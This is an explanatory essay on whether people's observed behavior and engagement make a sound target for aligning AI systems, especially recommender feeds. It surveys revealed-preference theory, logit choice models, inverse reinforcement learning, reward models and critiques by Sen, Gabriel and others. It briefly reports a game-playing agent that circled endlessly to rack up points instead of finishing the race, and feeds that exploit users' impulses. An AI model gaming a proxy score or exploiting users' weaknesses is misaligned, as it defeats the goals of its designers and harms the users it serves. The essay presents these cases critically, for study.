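# Revealed Preferences and Engagement Behavior as an Alignment Target

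## What it means to align an AI with behavior

An alignment target is what the designers of an AI system mean it to serve, such as a person's instructions or long-term interests. Designers who choose behavior as the target treat what people buy, click, watch and come back to as the best record of what they want, and build the system to supply more of those things. Economists call a want inferred from behavior a revealed preference, in contrast to a stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. On websites and in apps, this behavior is usually called engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies, visit length and return visits.

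The target has been used most widely in recommender systems, which select and order posts, videos, songs or products for each user. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) report that most of these systems optimize some form of engagement at their core, though they also use many other signals.

People inside and outside the AI industry still debate whether this was a good idea. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". He argued that the algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. Less than four months later, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and watching AI-generated videos. Altman's launch post,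 *Sora 2* (2025), said the aim was for most users to look back after six months and feel that the app had made their lives better. But he added that OpenAI would also help people who "truly just want to doom scroll", because it did not want to be paternalistic about how they spend their time. A company that holds both positions needs to know which users truly want to scroll, and it can't reliably infer that from the scrolling itself.

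### Six things an AI could serve

Suppose a woman opens a video app after dinner, meaning to watch one video. She watches twelve, goes to bed late and regrets it. The next evening she opens the app again. What should the app have done for her?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six targets, and they give different answers.

- Instructions: the system does what she tells it to do, so it plays the one video she asked for, however badly she described it.
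- Expressed intentions: the system does what she meant by the request, including the parts she left unsaid, such as that one video was the limit.
- Revealed preferences: the system does what her behavior indicates she prefers, and her history may hold a good many evenings of twelve videos.
- Informed preferences, which Gabriel's abstract calls "ideal" preferences: the system does what she would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts, among them how these evenings tend to end.
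- Interests or well-being: the system does what is best for her, objectively speaking, whether or not she would ask for it.
- Values: the system does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that, which can bring in the claims of people other than her.

Gabriel saw advantages in the third option, aligning AI with behavior. A system can observe behavior and respond in real time, without waiting for orders. Welfare economists have also studied the approach for a long time. His practical worries were that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behavior, and that records of people's behavior include few emergencies or other rare situations, where getting their wishes right may matter most.

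His deeper doubt was whether the fact that someone does a thing gives an AI any reason to help them do more of it. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they give the present too much weight. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. And people with few opportunities may stop wanting what they don't expect to get, so a system that serves only their remaining wants will treat the effects of deprivation as a matter of taste. Gabriel favored principles that combine several of the six, with some room for self-direction and some limits on harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which restates his list, describes "an emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not sufficient for robust alignment, which still leaves open how much weight they should get.

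### Proxies, tests and reward models

An engineer can't directly maximize what someone wants, so she uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, as watch time might for enjoyment. Stray and colleagues point out that most metrics are proxies, and that even a good one can change its meaning once important decisions depend on it, as test scores do when teachers teach to the test. When a system optimizes a proxy hard, small gaps between the proxy and the goal matter. Gabriel gives the example of an AI agent that other researchers had trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race.

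Companies commonly judge product changes with an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions on live users. Suppose a video app turns autoplay on for a random half of its users and off for the rest. If the autoplay half watches for longer, autoplay is very probably the cause. But longer watch time doesn't show that those users had a better evening. To learn about that, the company also has to measure something closer to it, for instance by asking them.

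A reward model, which is an AI model trained to score another system's outputs, does a related job in chatbot training. Usually, people compare answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they will favor, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. Those comparisons are stated judgments. If a company instead trained the reward model to predict which answers keep users talking, the training process would be much the same, but the target would be users' behavior.

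### A choice, a purchase and the next video

"Behavior" covers acts that differ a great deal as evidence, and arguments about revealed preference often slide from one to another.

Behavior is the best evidence of preference when people choose between options they know. If someone has eaten at both restaurants on a street, has a minute to think, and picks the Thai one, that is good evidence that she prefers it to the other tonight, but not evidence about restaurants that aren't on the street. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) are generally critical of preference-based methods, but they accept that in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people often know how to trade off considerations such as quality and cost. They also favor models of human decision-making that give more weight to choices people make after longer thought.

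Even a considered choice can be misleading evidence of a person's welfare or preferences. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* says that people's choices "sometimes" promote their welfare, because people lack information, pay limited attention, and mispredict how an option will affect them. Their outcomes may also differ greatly depending on whether a form asks them to opt in or opt out, which makes it unclear which outcome they prefer.

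Paying for something makes the choice stronger evidence of what a person wants in one respect, since the buyer gives up money she could have spent on something else, but weaker evidence in others. People usually pay before they know what owning the product is like, so a first purchase reflects an expectation, and a second one after the first has run out is better evidence. A subscription that renews automatically may reflect only inertia. Not buying is even harder to interpret, because it can mean that someone doesn't want the product or that she can't afford it. Some purchases are also impulses. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, list impulse buying alongside social pressure, addiction and passing fads among the things that revealed preferences combine with people's values, with no way to separate them.

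Engagement within a session is the weakest of the three. Watching the next video costs no money and may take no decision. Where autoplay is on, the viewer has to act in order to stop, so the data record inaction as a choice to keep watching. Often she can't compare the options either, since the app offers one video at a time and she hasn't seen the next one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a formal model of this problem. In the model, an impulsive response can carry the user on to the next item before she considers leaving, while a more forward-looking part of her decides whether to open the app. Longer sessions would mean happier users if the impulsive part had no influence, but because it does, they may or may not.

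Stray and colleagues note that if older users read more slowly, a metric that counts time on the page will overstate how satisfied they are. They define engagement as behaviors that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or other stakeholders. Under this definition, a click can count as engagement because it is a good sign for an advertiser, even if it means little to the person who clicked.

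The ordering is rough. A user who types a search or presses a thumbs-down button mid-session is making a fairly deliberate choice, while a shopper who grabs chocolate at the checkout is not deliberating much. The important factors seem to be how much the person knew, what else was on offer, what they gave up, and whether they could easily stop and think. Data at platform scale comes mostly from the weak end of the ordering, because people make many small in-session moves for every considered decision.

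### What an observer could conclude from twelve videos

The app logged twelve video plays that evening and another visit a day later, but not the user's plan to watch one video or their regret. Someone who knew all four facts could still interpret them in several ways.

- She wanted twelve videos. The plan was a poor forecast, the regret is a thing people feel they ought to express, and her return settles the matter. The app should line up more.
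- She wanted one, and each further video won out over her own judgment of what was best. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Economists often explain such reversals by present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. The app should help her stop.
- She is in the grip of a compulsion, a drive partly or wholly beyond her control, and coming back is a symptom of it. A rival account, the economists' theory of rational addiction, has her weighing the later costs and deciding that the evening is worth them.
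- The design did much of the work. Without a natural stopping point, twelve plays tell an observer about the app as well as about her.
- She enjoys the videos and wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022) class this as a guilty pleasure, a case where a person's preference about her own preferences runs against them.
- Weeks of recommendations gave her the taste. The log then partly records the app's earlier influence, and serving the taste will deepen it.

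Several of these can be true at once. The return visit is the hardest to interpret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it counts in the app's favor because the forward-looking part of her decided to return and expected the visit to be worth it on balance. It counts for much less if she opened the app out of habit.

More data of the same kind won't show which reading is right. An A/B test with autoplay off would help with the fourth, because if women like her then stop at two, the design was responsible for most of the rest. It wouldn't show whether two was better for them than twelve. Asking her could help, but asking also has limits. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalized news recommendation, compared the stated interests of 698 users with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had named. Yet on average their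 profiles gave that category a weight of only about 0.14 out of 1. According to the audit, statements capture a person's main orientation but miss much of the breadth and variation in what she reads. So behavior carries information that people leave out when they describe themselves, and a system that ignored it would serve them worse in some ways.

### The preferentist assumptions

The choice of target reflects a broader outlook that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferentism. They break it into four theses, which they describe as a cluster of views that most approaches to alignment share in part.

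The first claim is descriptive and holds that human behavior is well modeled as an approximate attempt to satisfy preferences, which a single numerical scale, called a utility or reward function, can represent. The second holds that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and that designers should build and analyze AI systems by that standard. According to the third, aligning an AI with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. The fourth extends this to many people, whose preferences the designers add up into one total.

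Alignment with behavior leans hardest on the first thesis. Unless doing is a fair guide to preferring, the log isn't evidence of a want at all. The word "approximate" gives some protection, since the standard models allow for random slips, and a stray click washes out over thousands of others. They don't protect against errors that all run in one direction. If the woman overshoots her plan every evening, a model that allows only for random error will conclude that she likes long evenings. (How such inferences work in detail is a subject in itself.)

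The target also needs the third thesis, that an AI should give a person what she prefers. This is a separate commitment, because one could accept that a user's behavior reveals exactly what she prefers and still deny, for any of Gabriel's reasons, that an app ought to supply it. The fourth thesis, about aggregation, applies once one objective serves millions of people. A company that ships whichever version raises average watch time is combining its users' watch time into one total, and a gain among many users can hide a loss among a few heavy users. The target can mostly do without the second thesis, about ideal rationality. A shopkeeper who restocks what sells follows revealed preference without any theory of ideal rationality, although a recommender that ranks items to maximize a predicted score does have the same form as that theory.

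Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use preferences as information but not as the target. On their view, a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant: it learns what its user prefers, stays uncertain where the evidence is weak, and puts her values ahead of her passing requests when the two conflict. People would have to negotiate what that ideal contains. A defender of revealed preference can fairly reply that this gives someone other than the user a say in what is good for her, which is the paternalism Altman was trying to avoid. The critics respond that every approach requires such judgments. Economists who try to repair revealed preference by excluding choices made under addiction or with poor information must first decide what counts as addiction and how much information is enough, and Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences alone can't settle either question.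 Edelman and colleagues propose richer models of people's values, but say this work is still mostly theoretical.

Recommender systems, meanwhile, still use the older approach of inferring preferences from behavior, and they do so at enormous scale. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that researchers in this field justify recommendations on the grounds that they satisfy users' preferences, but lack a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

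## How preferences are inferred from choices

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, giving economists a formal account of how choice relates to preference. Economic theory at the time explained purchases by the utility people got from them, which nobody could observe. Samuelson proposed to use only prices and purchases. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left them better off.

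### Consistent shoppers

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists call the basket she bought "revealed preferred" to the other. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she buys the second basket on another day, the first must be beyond her budget at that day's prices.

The following purchases violate the axiom. In week one, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for $10, although 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost $8. In week two the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears for $10, although 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost $8. Each week she passed up a cheaper basket that she bought in the other week. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no single ranking of baskets can explain both purchases. The axiom shows that her choices are inconsistent but not why. Her tastes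 may have changed, or she may take a high price as a sign of quality.

The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it misses longer loops. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea never reverses a choice between two drinks, but has no overall ranking. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, warn that standard welfare analysis may not be informative enough about consumers who satisfy the weak axiom without maximizing any utility function. The generalized axiom rules out these loops. If a shopper's purchases form a chain in which she could have afforded the next basket each time she bought one, then the first basket must have cost at least as much as the last at the prices where she bought the last.

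In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this condition captures everything utility maximization implies about a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give his theorem as four equivalent statements:

- Some preference ordering explains every purchase, and under it there is always a slightly different basket that the shopper would like better.
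- The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom.
- There is a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t, where p stands for the prices and x for the basket.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

The inequalities make the theorem practical because a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. The values of uₜ and λₜ it finds define a utility function U(x), which is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases.

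A shopper who passes the test behaves as if she were maximizing some utility function under which she could always be a little better off. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a constant utility function would explain any purchases, because someone who is indifferent between everything might buy anything.

The function is also not unique. A second shopper might buy a mostly-apple basket when apples are cheap and a mostly-pear basket when pears are cheap. She spends $8 each week, and the other basket would have cost $10. With both λ's set to 1, the inequalities hold whether the apple basket gets a u of 1 and the pear basket 0, or the reverse. Her purchases therefore fit both a utility function that ranks the apple basket higher and one that ranks the pear basket higher, so we can't infer from them which she would take if someone offered her either for free.

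The theorem also does not show whether her purchases are good for her, since someone with a steady craving can pass the test as easily as someone with a steady taste.

### Choices with noise in them

A test that a single slip can fail is of little use on a log of a million clicks. Statisticians and engineers instead use a rule under which better options are merely more likely. It goes by several names, among them the Luce rule, logit, softmax and Boltzmann rationality:

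P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b))

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, the sum runs over all the available options b, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow utility. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the option with the highest utility.

With two options, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(β[u(a) − u(b)]), so the natural logarithm of the odds is the utility gap multiplied by β. If a viewer picks cooking videos over chess videos 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the logarithm is about 1. A rate of 88% would give about 2. The choices can't separate β from the utility gap, so a strong preference with careless choosing can produce the same choice rates as a mild preference with careful choosing.

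*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economics and machine learning interpret the noise in choices. In the economists' version, the viewer always picks what is best for her at that moment, but the observer can't see some of her reasons, such as her mood. If those hidden terms follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, her choices follow the logit rule. Some machine-learning methods use the same rule but treat the randomness as error. The 27% of occasions when she chose chess were therefore right for her under the first interpretation, but mistakes under the second. The difference matters for whether an app should keep offering her chess, but a better fit to the data won't show which interpretation is correct.

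The rule also implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Adding a second chess video almost identical to the first lowers the predicted share for cooking from 73% to 58%, but a viewer who simply prefers cooking to chess would presumably keep choosing cooking about as often as before. This makes the rule awkward to apply to feeds with many near-identical videos.

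### From single choices to sequences and comparisons

Most behavior is a sequence of acts, each affecting what comes next. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 to handle such sequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from the behavior.

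A driver might choose routes based on time, tolls and hills. In the common "maximum entropy" version, the algorithm starts by guessing how much she cares about each. It then simulates how a noisily rational driver with those weights would travel, using the logit rule, except that the value of a turn now includes the discounted value of wherever it leads. If the real driver climbs fewer hills than the simulated one, the algorithm increases the penalty for hills and tries again, adjusting the weights until the totals for time, tolls and hills match. Ng and Russell's original method instead looked for rewards under which the expert's behavior beat every alternative by a clear margin, so it handled noisy or imperfect demonstrations poorly.

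Rawat and Rust show that the maximum entropy method is nearly the same as a family of models that economists had developed separately. The method can predict well. An early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes in data held back for testing. Google Maps later fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Driving is a favorable case, though, because drivers mostly know where they want to go and few regret going there.

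The reward models used to train chatbots rest on the same assumption. In the version Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, the model gives a score r to each of two pieces of AI behavior, A and B, and the probability that a person picks A is exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed picks as probable as possible. If raters favor one of two answers 73% of the time, the scores will end up about 1 apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as an extension of Boltzmann rationality from goal-directed acts to stated comparisons. It has the same weakness, because the model can't distinguish a bias that most raters share from a feature of good answers.

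### What behavior leaves open

The identification problem in economics is whether perfect knowledge of someone's behavior would be enough to determine her preferences. For sequences of choices, it would not be.

A person's choice probabilities alone don't determine her rewards, partly because there are fewer independent probabilities than rewards. If she faces ten situations with three possible actions in each, there are thirty rewards to infer. But the three choice probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so her behavior provides only twenty independent numbers.

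One can write down the rival explanations exactly. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s, let γ be the discount on the future, and let h be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Then the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(next situation)] − h(s)

produces the same behavior as r. It pays a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes it back on leaving, so it never changes which course of action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) draws the conclusion that no estimator can tell such rewards apart from behavioral data alone. Rawat and Rust give an even plainer example. Set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. That "explains" her behavior perfectly and adds nothing to a description of it.

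Rewards that fit a user's current choices equally well can imply different behavior once the environment changes. This is harmless when the aim is to predict what the same person will do on the same app, but it matters to a designer who wants to know what users would do without autoplay.

Each way of pinning down the rewards adds something from outside the data. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues did this for readers of serialized fiction, who weigh the cost of the next episode against the value of continuing the story. They set the payoff of quitting at zero, which let them separate enjoyment of an episode from anticipation of later ones. That is reasonable if quitting is easy and has no value of its own. But stopping let the woman with the twelve videos sleep, so a model that set the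 value of stopping at zero would get the value of watching wrong even while matching her log perfectly.

Observing the same person in two environments can also help identify her rewards. If actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two environments, and she is noisily rational in both, her rewards can be inferred up to a constant. This is a good argument for experiments that change the product, but the inference still assumes that she is noisily rational.

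Work from 2025 and 2026 has clarified and sometimes weakened the assumptions needed to infer preferences from choices, but hasn't removed them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates predicting behavior from recovering rewards. It notes that when the assumed model of decision-making is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. A review of travel research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), adds that if the model omits something relevant, the estimated reward can also reflect the traveler's beliefs and constraints. For example, if the model leaves out the fact that a commuter has no bus service, the commuter would seem to prefer driving.

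Some results are more encouraging. Rawat and Rust report that researchers can reliably predict certain changes in behavior even when the rewards themselves remain uncertain. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the choices people delegate to an AI agent as a mixture of two Luce rules, one for the human's preferences and one for the AI's own. He proves that an observer can generally work out how similar the two sets of preferences are, even from the AI's choices alone. The proof assumes that both parties follow the Luce rule, and it does not address whether choices are a good guide to the human's preferences.

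### Beliefs, menus and commitments

Philosophers and economists objected to revealed preference long before it reached machine learning. Part of the dispute is about what "preference" means. In older theories of utility, a preference was a state of mind that explained a choice. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this with revealed preference theory, in which choice comes first and the preference ordering is only a formal representation of it. Under that definition, people always choose what they prefer unless their choices are inconsistent.

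The economist Amartya Sen challenged this definition in the 1970s. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Prisoners who follow a moral code and stay silent act as if they had different preferences from their real ones, so an observer who infers their preferences from their behavior will get them wrong. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called such conduct "commitment", which means knowingly choosing an option that is worse for one's own welfare than another available option. It differs from sympathy, where helping someone else makes the helper feel better. Sen objected to "definitional egoism", his term for a theory that treats every consistent chooser as pursuing their own interest.

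Sen later argued that whether choices are consistent depends on context. A polite guest takes nothing when offered the last apple in a bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. But she cares about not taking the last apple, so describing her options only as "apple" and "no apple" leaves out what matters to her. Economists can restore consistency by treating the last apple as a different option from one of several, but they need to know her reasons to draw that distinction.

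The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that choices are evidence of preferences only in combination with what the chooser believes, so preferences can't simply be defined by choices. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, although that life was in fact available. Similarly, a viewer who clicks on a misleading thumbnail wants the video she expects, so her click doesn't show that she prefers the one she gets.

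Some AI systems try to infer a person's beliefs and preferences together. *AutoToM* (2025) uses Bayesian inverse planning, which starts from a model of how goals and beliefs produce actions and works backward from what a person did to the goals and beliefs that would best explain it. The calculation quickly becomes hard. *MindZero* (2026) notes that there can be infinitely many hypotheses, and that testing each one means simulating the plans of someone with those goals and beliefs.

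Preferences are easier to infer from choices when beliefs are known, and vice versa. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves from the safe assumption that they wanted to win the game. Economists usually do the reverse and assume that people's beliefs are accurate to infer what they want. On a video app, users' beliefs and preferences are both in doubt.

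### The rational agent and its opposite

The difficulties so far concern people who choose reasonably well given their beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when an observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all her skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because some planner would connect them. For example, a rational agent who wants R behaves exactly like an anti-rational agent who wants −R and always picks what is worst by its own lights. Someone who watches twelve videos could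 therefore be a rational agent who loves them or an anti-rational agent who hates them. The two agents behave identically in every environment, so neither more data nor new experiments can distinguish them.

The natural reply is that the anti-rational story is absurd and that a sensible learner would favor the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. Worse, some of the simplest explanations are useless:

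- The person wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces this behavior regardless.
- At every moment she wants exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she is perfectly anti-rational.

A realistic account of someone's wants and biases needs far more detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Much of that detail isn't contained in the behavior, so a preference for short explanations counts against the realistic account. This last step is a conjecture supported by argument rather than proof, and the result depends on using a reasonable programming language to measure length.

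The second of those useless explanations should look familiar. A recommender that treats every play as a want has more or less adopted it.

People's preferences may still be knowable, since people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would make it possible to infer preferences from data. That seems right for extreme cases, since nobody seriously believes that the woman hates every video she plays. But reasonable people differ on whether the twelfth video was a pleasure or a lapse, and they share the fewest assumptions about cases like that.

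### Adding a model of the mind

One response is to include the biases in the model, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their algorithm allows for agents who hold false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and it infers the bias and the preferences together. In one of their examples, a person sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A model with only random noise would explain this as a preference for doughnuts or a random mistake. Their model allows another explanation, that he preferred the café but gave in when the doughnuts were close. If someone else takes a longer route that avoids the shop, the detour is evidence that she expects to be tempted.

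This works if the list of biases is complete enough and each is modeled in the right mathematical form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a list depends on the current state of psychology, and that missing an important bias would distort the inferred preferences. Other researchers have proposed learning the biases from data along with the preferences. That brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unless the kinds of error the algorithm can infer are limited, for instance by assuming that people are close to rational.

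In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should infer people's mental states before deciding what to supply. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what a household eats and orders more of it. Its owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry detects how fast he finishes them and orders large ones. It predicts his eating correctly but leaves him worse off, because it treats the small bags as a shortage when they were a compromise between his craving and his wish to limit it.

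They compare behavioral data to sonar. A submarine commander needs the physics of sound in water to interpret the time an echo takes to return, and interpreting clicks likewise requires a psychology that explains how states of mind produce them. They cite an audit which found that Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even though users said they valued those posts equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, showed no such pattern. The researchers attribute the difference to automatic behavior. In a laboratory experiment that supports this explanation, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

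They advise comparing several behaviors. Clicking is often automatic, while finishing an article or writing a comment takes more thought, so designers should be most suspicious of content that attracts many clicks but few deliberate responses. A company can also survey a small sample of users, learn how their answers relate to their behavior, and apply the pattern to similar users who weren't surveyed. Even a partial correction can help. Search engines, for example, improved once designers allowed for people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top.

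Each step again requires assumptions or data from outside the log. Even the most deliberate behavior on record may be partly automatic, so estimating what fully deliberate users would want requires extrapolating the trend beyond the data, and psychology rarely supplies the exact formula. The surveys have to measure what people want on reflection, and the link between survey answers and behavior has to hold for people outside the sample. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say they don't yet know of a formal technique that combines the psychology and the machine learning.

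They also define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. By that definition, the man's decision to buy small bags reflects his preference, rather than his eating the large one. Many people would agree, but this is a judgment about which of his choices should count, and it can't be inferred from any record of what he eats.

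## The case for serving what people choose

To correct people's choices, designers must first decide which ones were mistakes. Defenders of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should decide what producers make and offer, would prefer that no one make that judgment for others.

### The consumer as voter

In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter called the market "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used the comparison in 1922 against socialists who said that rich owners ruled everyone else under capitalism. He argued that consumers are in charge because owners lose money if they ignore what consumers want. William Harold Hutt, a London-trained economist in Cape Town, named the idea "consumers' sovereignty" in his 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. By his definition, consumers are sovereign as long as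 they haven't handed over to the state the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. In *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Desmarais-Tremblay recounts that one reviewer said he couldn't understand what the term meant.

Hutt adapted the phrase from John Stuart Mill, who had asked in *On Liberty* (1859) where an individual's sovereignty over himself should end and society's authority begin. According to *Retrospectives* (Persky, 1993), Hutt paid only passing attention to welfare and efficiency and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. He didn't assume that shoppers know what is best for them. He thought their surroundings shaped their tastes, and he disliked many of those tastes, but he held that people must tolerate tastes they can't approve of. Evidence that people choose badly therefore does little to weaken Hutt's argument, though it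 counts against the more common claim that markets give people what is good for them.

Some defenders of the market disliked the term "consumer sovereignty." *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, a free-market treatise, complains that many writers turned consumer sovereignty into an ideal and then faulted real markets for falling short.

The encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* distinguishes consumer sovereignty from freedom of choice with two imaginary governments. One uses questionnaires to find out what people want and supplies it without letting anyone shop, so people have consumer sovereignty but no freedom of choice. The other sets its own production goals and lets people buy whatever results, so they have only freedom of choice. A recommender system that infers what users want and fills a feed with it somewhat resembles the first government. Arguments for letting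 people choose therefore don't automatically support software that chooses for them based on their past choices.

### Why defer to choices

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere in her private affairs will probably do it wrongly. The woman who watched twelve videos after dinner may have had a miserable day, or a baby who would wake her at midnight anyway. The app's designers don't know that. When she chooses for herself, she can act on what she knows without explaining it to them.

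Overriding a person's choice might also be disrespectful, even if the designers are right about what is good for her. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an argument of this kind by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. Giving her reasons leaves that control with her, while exploiting her psychological foibles takes some of it away, even when the aim is to help her. A parent may limit a two-year-old's chocolate, but an adult can reasonably resent the same treatment. This is a good argument against covertly steering people, whether toward healthier habits or longer sessions, so a company can't use it to defend every design that raises watch time.

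A third reason for deferring to choices is that they usually take more effort than statements. Anyone can tell a survey that she likes documentaries, and the answer is easy to give and sounds good, but watching one takes an hour. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a version of this argument in court. The blog post *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* points out that people making decisions on behalf of others who aren't part of the conversation can infer what those others want from the choices they make, and then help them get it. Designers are usually in this position, since few users are present when a company sets its metrics.

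The remaining argument is that serving what people choose limits designers' power over users. Designers told to serve users' true interests have a lot of room to substitute their own idea of a good life, or one that suits the company, and outsiders will struggle to prove them wrong. It is easier to check whether they are serving what people choose. This target also protects unfashionable tastes from a small group of people whose decisions affect millions. But designers still have much discretion under a behavioral target, because they decide which behavior to count and how much weight to give a return visit relative to a click.

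### What people will buy

Matthew Barnett, a writer and AI researcher, thinks AI will end up serving ordinary revealed preferences whether or not it should. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), he predicts that if engineers learn to make AIs pursue the goals people give them, people will use those AIs mainly to increase their own consumption. He notes that voluntary gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of American household spending in 2019, and that people still spend mostly on themselves, their families and their friends, although they are many times richer than their ancestors. Many people also eat meat despite being uneasy about animal suffering.

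Barnett's argument about AI itself rests on demand. Employers hire people who will work for them, and someone who insisted on working for all of humanity would have trouble finding a job. Barnett expects customers to apply the same standard to AIs. The AIs they choose might obey laws and moral norms, but those norms would reflect what people actually want rather than lofty ideals.

Barnett is only predicting this, and he thinks this kind of alignment could do more harm than good. For example, if AIs that can suffer turned out to be more productive, consumers might accept their suffering as they now accept factory farming.

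Household budgets do leave out some of what people value. People also vote, boycott and campaign, and many food companies have promised to switch to cage-free eggs although few of their customers were buying them. Barnett, posting as MatthewJBar, has answered a similar point by noting that emissions kept rising through decades of public concern about climate change. That seems a fair reply about the average person's priorities. But his evidence concerns what people buy, and people sometimes buy help resisting their own impulses. A customer with ordinary, selfish preferences might well choose an assistant that nags her to exercise over one that keeps her chatting until midnight.

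### The inner rational agent

Many behavioral economists agree that policy should respect people's preferences, but want to correct for errors first. They try to work out what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and argue that the purified preferences may not exist.

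One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so one of the two prices seems to be a mistake, but we can't tell which from the difference alone.

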